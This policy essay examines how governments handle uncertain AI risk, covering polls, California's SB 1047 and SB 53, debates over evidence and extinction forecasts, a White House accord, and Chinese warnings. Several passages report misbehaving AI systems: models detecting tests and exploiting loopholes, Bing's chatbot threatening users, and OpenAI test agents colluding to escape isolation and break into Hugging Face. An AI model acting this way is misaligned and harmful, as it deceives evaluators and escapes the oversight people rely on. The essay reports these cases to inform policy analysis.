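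Those surveys ended in February 2025 and measured views of scientists, which can stay similar across parties while views of the danger diverge. Polls from 2026 suggest a party gap may be opening. A poll that ended on 1 June, reported by YouGov (2026), found Democrats only slightly more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was much wider in September in both the AP-NORC poll and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

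| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 1 June: AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Pew, late June: more concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| YouGov, September: the risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AP-NORC, late September: AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The pollsters asked different questions, so this table does not establish a fourfold increase in one summer. "Very serious" counts only the most worried people, among whom party differences may be larger. Only the first and last rows use similar wording, and they come from different pollsters. To confirm the change, one pollster would have to ask comparable samples the same question more than once.

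Other evidence suggests that partisanship affects some views of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. This may reflect who was president more than what people thought of AI.

Even so, opinion is far less divided on AI than on climate change. A majority of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither. Neither party is yet identified with the issue as the Democrats came to be with climate change, so many voters have no party position on AI to defend.

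## How has uncertainty about AI risk shaped policy?

Governments have had to make decisions about AI while experts still disagree about how dangerous it will become. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, they commissioned a regular review of the evidence, roughly equivalent to the IPCC's assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve within months but evidence about their effects takes longer to collect. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

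The AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. This early rule may become outdated. It uses the amount of training computation as a proxy for danger because developers were then improving their models mainly by making them larger. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power when they answer questions. A model below the threshold may therefore be more dangerous than an older one above it, though the European Commission can change the threshold.

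Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive in time, and for AI it may not. Bengio and colleagues say that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. By contrast, a town can wait a year for a survey of whether its land is sinking, because the survey doesn't affect how the land moves.

The dilemma is much less severe for harms that already happen, such as fraud, than for dangers that depend on future systems, where researchers rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Companies have sometimes taken precautions without waiting for proof. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They still released the models, so they treated the uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards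 but not to take the more burdensome step of withholding release.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom called for practices "rooted in science and fact". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Besides the uncertainty, Newsom objected that the bill ignored smaller models.

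*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats the veto as part of a wider call for "evidence-based AI policy". It cites a 2024 article in which the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado went further, saying that lawmakers should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with other tools. For example, a chatbot that supplies a recipe for poison adds little danger if people can find the same recipe with a search engine.

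Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it. Harms that are easy to measure also get more attention than harms that aren't. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the same model may still describe members of that group in subtly worse terms. There is also no evidence of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

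Critics of recent calls for evidence compare them with those of the tobacco industry's defenders. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" against smoking. That evidence had been strong for about ten years, so the doctor's mistake was denying that it existed, not asking for it. The tobacco case is therefore a good reason to distrust people who deny strong evidence, but a weaker reason to act where strong evidence doesn't exist, as with human extinction from AI. The 1987 ozone treaty is a better precedent for acting in such cases, because governments signed it before scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole.

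Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by banning a use, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them document their tests. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Lawmakers may wait a long time for companies to reveal the marginal risk of their models if no law requires companies to measure it.

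They list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they counted nine of the 15 in the European Union, three in China and one in the United States. The American one was a government AI safety institute, which placed no duty on companies.

The other side holds a similar view on this point. Bommasani and his co-authors called for model registration, testing and incident reporting in 2024, although Casper and colleagues complain that their proposal gave regulators no particular role in these measures. Bommasani has since supported rules requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company affiliations that it didn't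 list. The omission is a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Researchers can agree that more evidence is needed even when they disagree about the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, says governments could greatly help research by getting developers of advanced AI to be more open and report more.

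Some disagreements will remain after any amount of reporting because they are partly about values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. But Koçak and colleagues found that the two men disagree about whether benefits to people on average justify the disruption to those who lose out, and about whether displaced workers will recover without government help.

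Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues say the burden would be light because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take some of the most demanding steps, but that argument applies less to a smaller company with no safety department. A required report can also give false comfort if the company chooses what goes into it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger of information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. Rules that produce evidence therefore work better if someone outside the company can check it.

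Critics also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good reply as long as lawmakers respond to the reports as a whole rather than to a few alarming sentences.

California later adopted something close to this approach. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they wrote that evidence should include predictions and analysis as well as observed harms, and stressed the value of acting early. State senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored the vetoed bill, revised a new bill to follow their recommendations, and Newsom signed it as SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious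 incidents. Although the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe was still incomplete, Newsom accepted a law that mostly requires companies to disclose information, after rejecting one that would have required them to take steps to prevent catastrophes.

### Can extinction probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They consider three ways of defending such an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. No such theory exists for how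 AI will develop or whether people will be able to control it.

Forecasts of AI risk rest on the forecaster's own judgement. In a 2022 tournament that rewarded participants for persuading one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. People with a strong record of forecasting other events gave a median of 0.38 percent, about an eighth of the AI experts' median.

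Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that even the best track record doesn't make a forecaster reliable on very unlikely events. One forecaster always gives the correct probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two will disagree on only about one question in 100, and their scores on that question will barely differ. By one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which of them was better. Yet the second forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 percent, which is ten thousand times too high.

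Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Casper and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that companies and researchers with a stake in AI produce evidence that understates its harms. Both could be right, because the first complaint is about forecasts and the second is about studies of existing systems. A forecaster's track record wouldn't reveal most underestimates either, because someone who has answered 500 questions has probably seen too few one-in-a-thousand events to show whether her estimates of them are too low.

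The case against probabilities is weaker when it comes to communication. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the risk at 15 percent. They take this to show how badly people interpret such numbers. But if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she meant 15 percent, and the misunderstanding would have stayed hidden.

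Probabilities can also be useful for events without close precedents. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this example, since they agree that forecasting works for international politics, where forecasters can learn from many other wars and crises. They also see value in forecasting AI's measurable progress and economic effects. The example therefore supports forecasting in general, but gives little support to estimates of extinction risk.

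Their strongest argument is about political legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify the restrictions to the people who lose by them, and "some experts guessed 10 percent" is a poor justification. They conclude that governments should adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

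A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked whether governments should choose policies that would help if the risk were high. A policy that is harmless if the danger is negligible can still be far too weak if the danger is real. Better forecasts wouldn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, because restrictions take away freedom. Someone who thinks that building a dangerous system imposes a risk on others without their consent would put it on the developer.

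By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how transformative AI could be. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they had compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a faster way to test drugs safely.

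They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to get early warning of it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written. They think AI is much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, so its success at those may exaggerate how close it is to replacing researchers. On the day they published this, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of when AI will replace researchers forward to 2027. A few rejected papers can't refute a forecast about the following year, but repeating the test on each new generation of models could show which group is closer to the truth.

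Kapoor and colleagues want governments to put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Better-protected hospital computers, for example, would be useful whether the attacker were an AI agent, a criminal using AI or a criminal without it, so resilience is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, describes how climate activists long treated adapting to warming as a form of surrender, and warns people working on AI safety against the same mistake. But society can't recover from extinction, so someone who considers extinction fairly likely will reasonably want prevention as well.

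### Which policies need the most certainty?

Policies need more certainty if they cost more or prevent less of the harm. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $200 billion. With invented costs and effects, the action thresholds for five policies would be:

| Policy | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $10 million | 2% | 0.25% |
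| Outside audits | $100 million | 10% | 0.5% |
| Three-month hold on one model | $1 billion | 50% | 1% |
| Pause by all developers | $60 billion | 100% | 30% |
| Pause by one country while others continue | $60 billion | 20% | 150%, so never |

The last row explains why American politicians keep bringing up China. A pause that only one country observes may cost that country almost as much as a worldwide pause and prevent much less harm. But if the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion instead, the worldwide pause would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.3 percent. Both median forecasts from the 2022 tournament are above that figure, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too unreliable to use. The argument over forecasts hardly matters for incident reporting, because AI systems already cause incidents worth reporting.

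Most rules that governments have adopted so far are near the top of the table. Europe's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers to report serious incidents. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories didn't have to agree about the risk of extinction. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

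The accord is voluntary, although the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so unless they come early, the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards are set.

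Licences require more certainty than audits because a company can't act until officials approve. Officials would need to tell dangerous models from safe ones before release, but Bengio and colleagues say that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how risky a model will be in real use. Licensing would therefore block some harmless models or approve some dangerous ones, depending on how strict officials were.

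In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

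A court can protect a company from officials who act on a rumour, but "imminent" is a demanding standard for a danger that may be visible only at the last moment. In the invented example, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would justify a three-month hold, which would save $10 billion on average and cost $1 billion. If the catastrophe were three years away, however, the government would probably lose in court. A lower standard for short holds and a higher one for permanent blocks would fit their costs better.

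### Did events move policy more than research?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

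Five months before the July break-in, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in tests. They had also written that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The break-in didn't meet that definition, but it had something in common with the exploitation of loopholes and made that finding much easier for people outside the field to grasp.

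If events move policy more than research does, we would expect governments to respond to the break-in in ways they hadn't responded to the reports. This is what happened afterwards in the United States:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Is it clearly a result of the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | No |
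| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | No |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails" | No |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Yes |
| 19 November | Trump opposes "any form of robust regulation" | No |
| 3 December | The White House sets deadlines for safety teams and auditors | No |

California's lawsuit clearly depends on the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Research may still affect the outcome, because earlier studies of AI agents that broke out of their tests could help the state argue that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. A lawsuit of this kind also avoids the evidence dilemma, because the court can decide what happened in July and whether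 OpenAI was careless without estimating the chance of extinction.

Trump's change of tone is much harder to explain. The Associated Press reported his "hoax" remark in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026), about two months after the break-in, so the break-in is unlikely to have changed his mind by itself. He signed the accord 15 days after the remark. One of its commitments, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), is to protect against unintended access to computer systems. That closely fits the July attack, but officials worried about ordinary hackers might have asked for the same commitment. Other possible causes are the companies' wish to reassure the public, the approaching elections and polls showing widespread worry about AI.

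The change may also be smaller than the two best-known quotations suggest. In Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026), Trump accepted guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, in Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026), he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed robust regulation. Someone can consistently believe that the threat of human extinction from AI is a hoax and that companies should hire auditors to prevent hacking. The accord requires so little that Trump could support it without changing his mind about the larger danger.

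So far, we know only that the accord came after the break-in. To show that the break-in caused it, we would need evidence like the later testimony of DuPont's managers, who said that the science had persuaded them to stop making CFCs. Memos from the weeks before the signing, or interviews with the officials who drafted the accord, could show whether those officials had the break-in in mind.

*Notes from the other existential risk* questions whether a crisis can do much by itself. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 didn't lead to climate policy in proportion to the danger. The essay draws on the writer Roman Krznaric to argue that rapid change needs a crisis, new ideas and a movement that keeps up the pressure, and that AI safety still lacks the movement. After the break-in, some people dismissed it as a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off, and news coverage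 shifted to other subjects. California's lawsuit suggests that a government with the legal power to act can respond to a crisis without a mass movement, but suing one company is much easier than passing a law that binds every company.

Expert advice has also shaped law without a disaster. SB 53 followed the recommendations of Newsom's advisers and became law ten months before the break-in. Europe's AI Act is even older. Its first draft, from 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during negotiations that continued after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The release may well have influenced the lawmakers, although it was a successful product rather than an accident. The American record since July is too short for a fair comparison, because legislatures often take years to respond to research or events.

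### China's warnings

China had rules on AI well before its strongest official warnings. By February 2025, Casper and colleagues had identified Chinese requirements for registering models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting whistleblowers. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

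The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). The essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The mention of escaping constraints may refer to the July break-in, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

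Chinese and American leaders had the same incomplete evidence, but an official Chinese journal treated extinction as a serious possibility two months after the American president called it a hoax. The state of the science can't explain that difference, but political incentives might. The American government fears slowing the companies that lead the field, while China's rulers have their own reasons to distrust any technology that escapes control. Trump's condition that guardrails mustn't leave the United States far behind would be easier to meet if China adopted similar ones. So far China has offered a warning and a promise to legislate, and American officials would need a way to check what Chinese developers do before relying on either.
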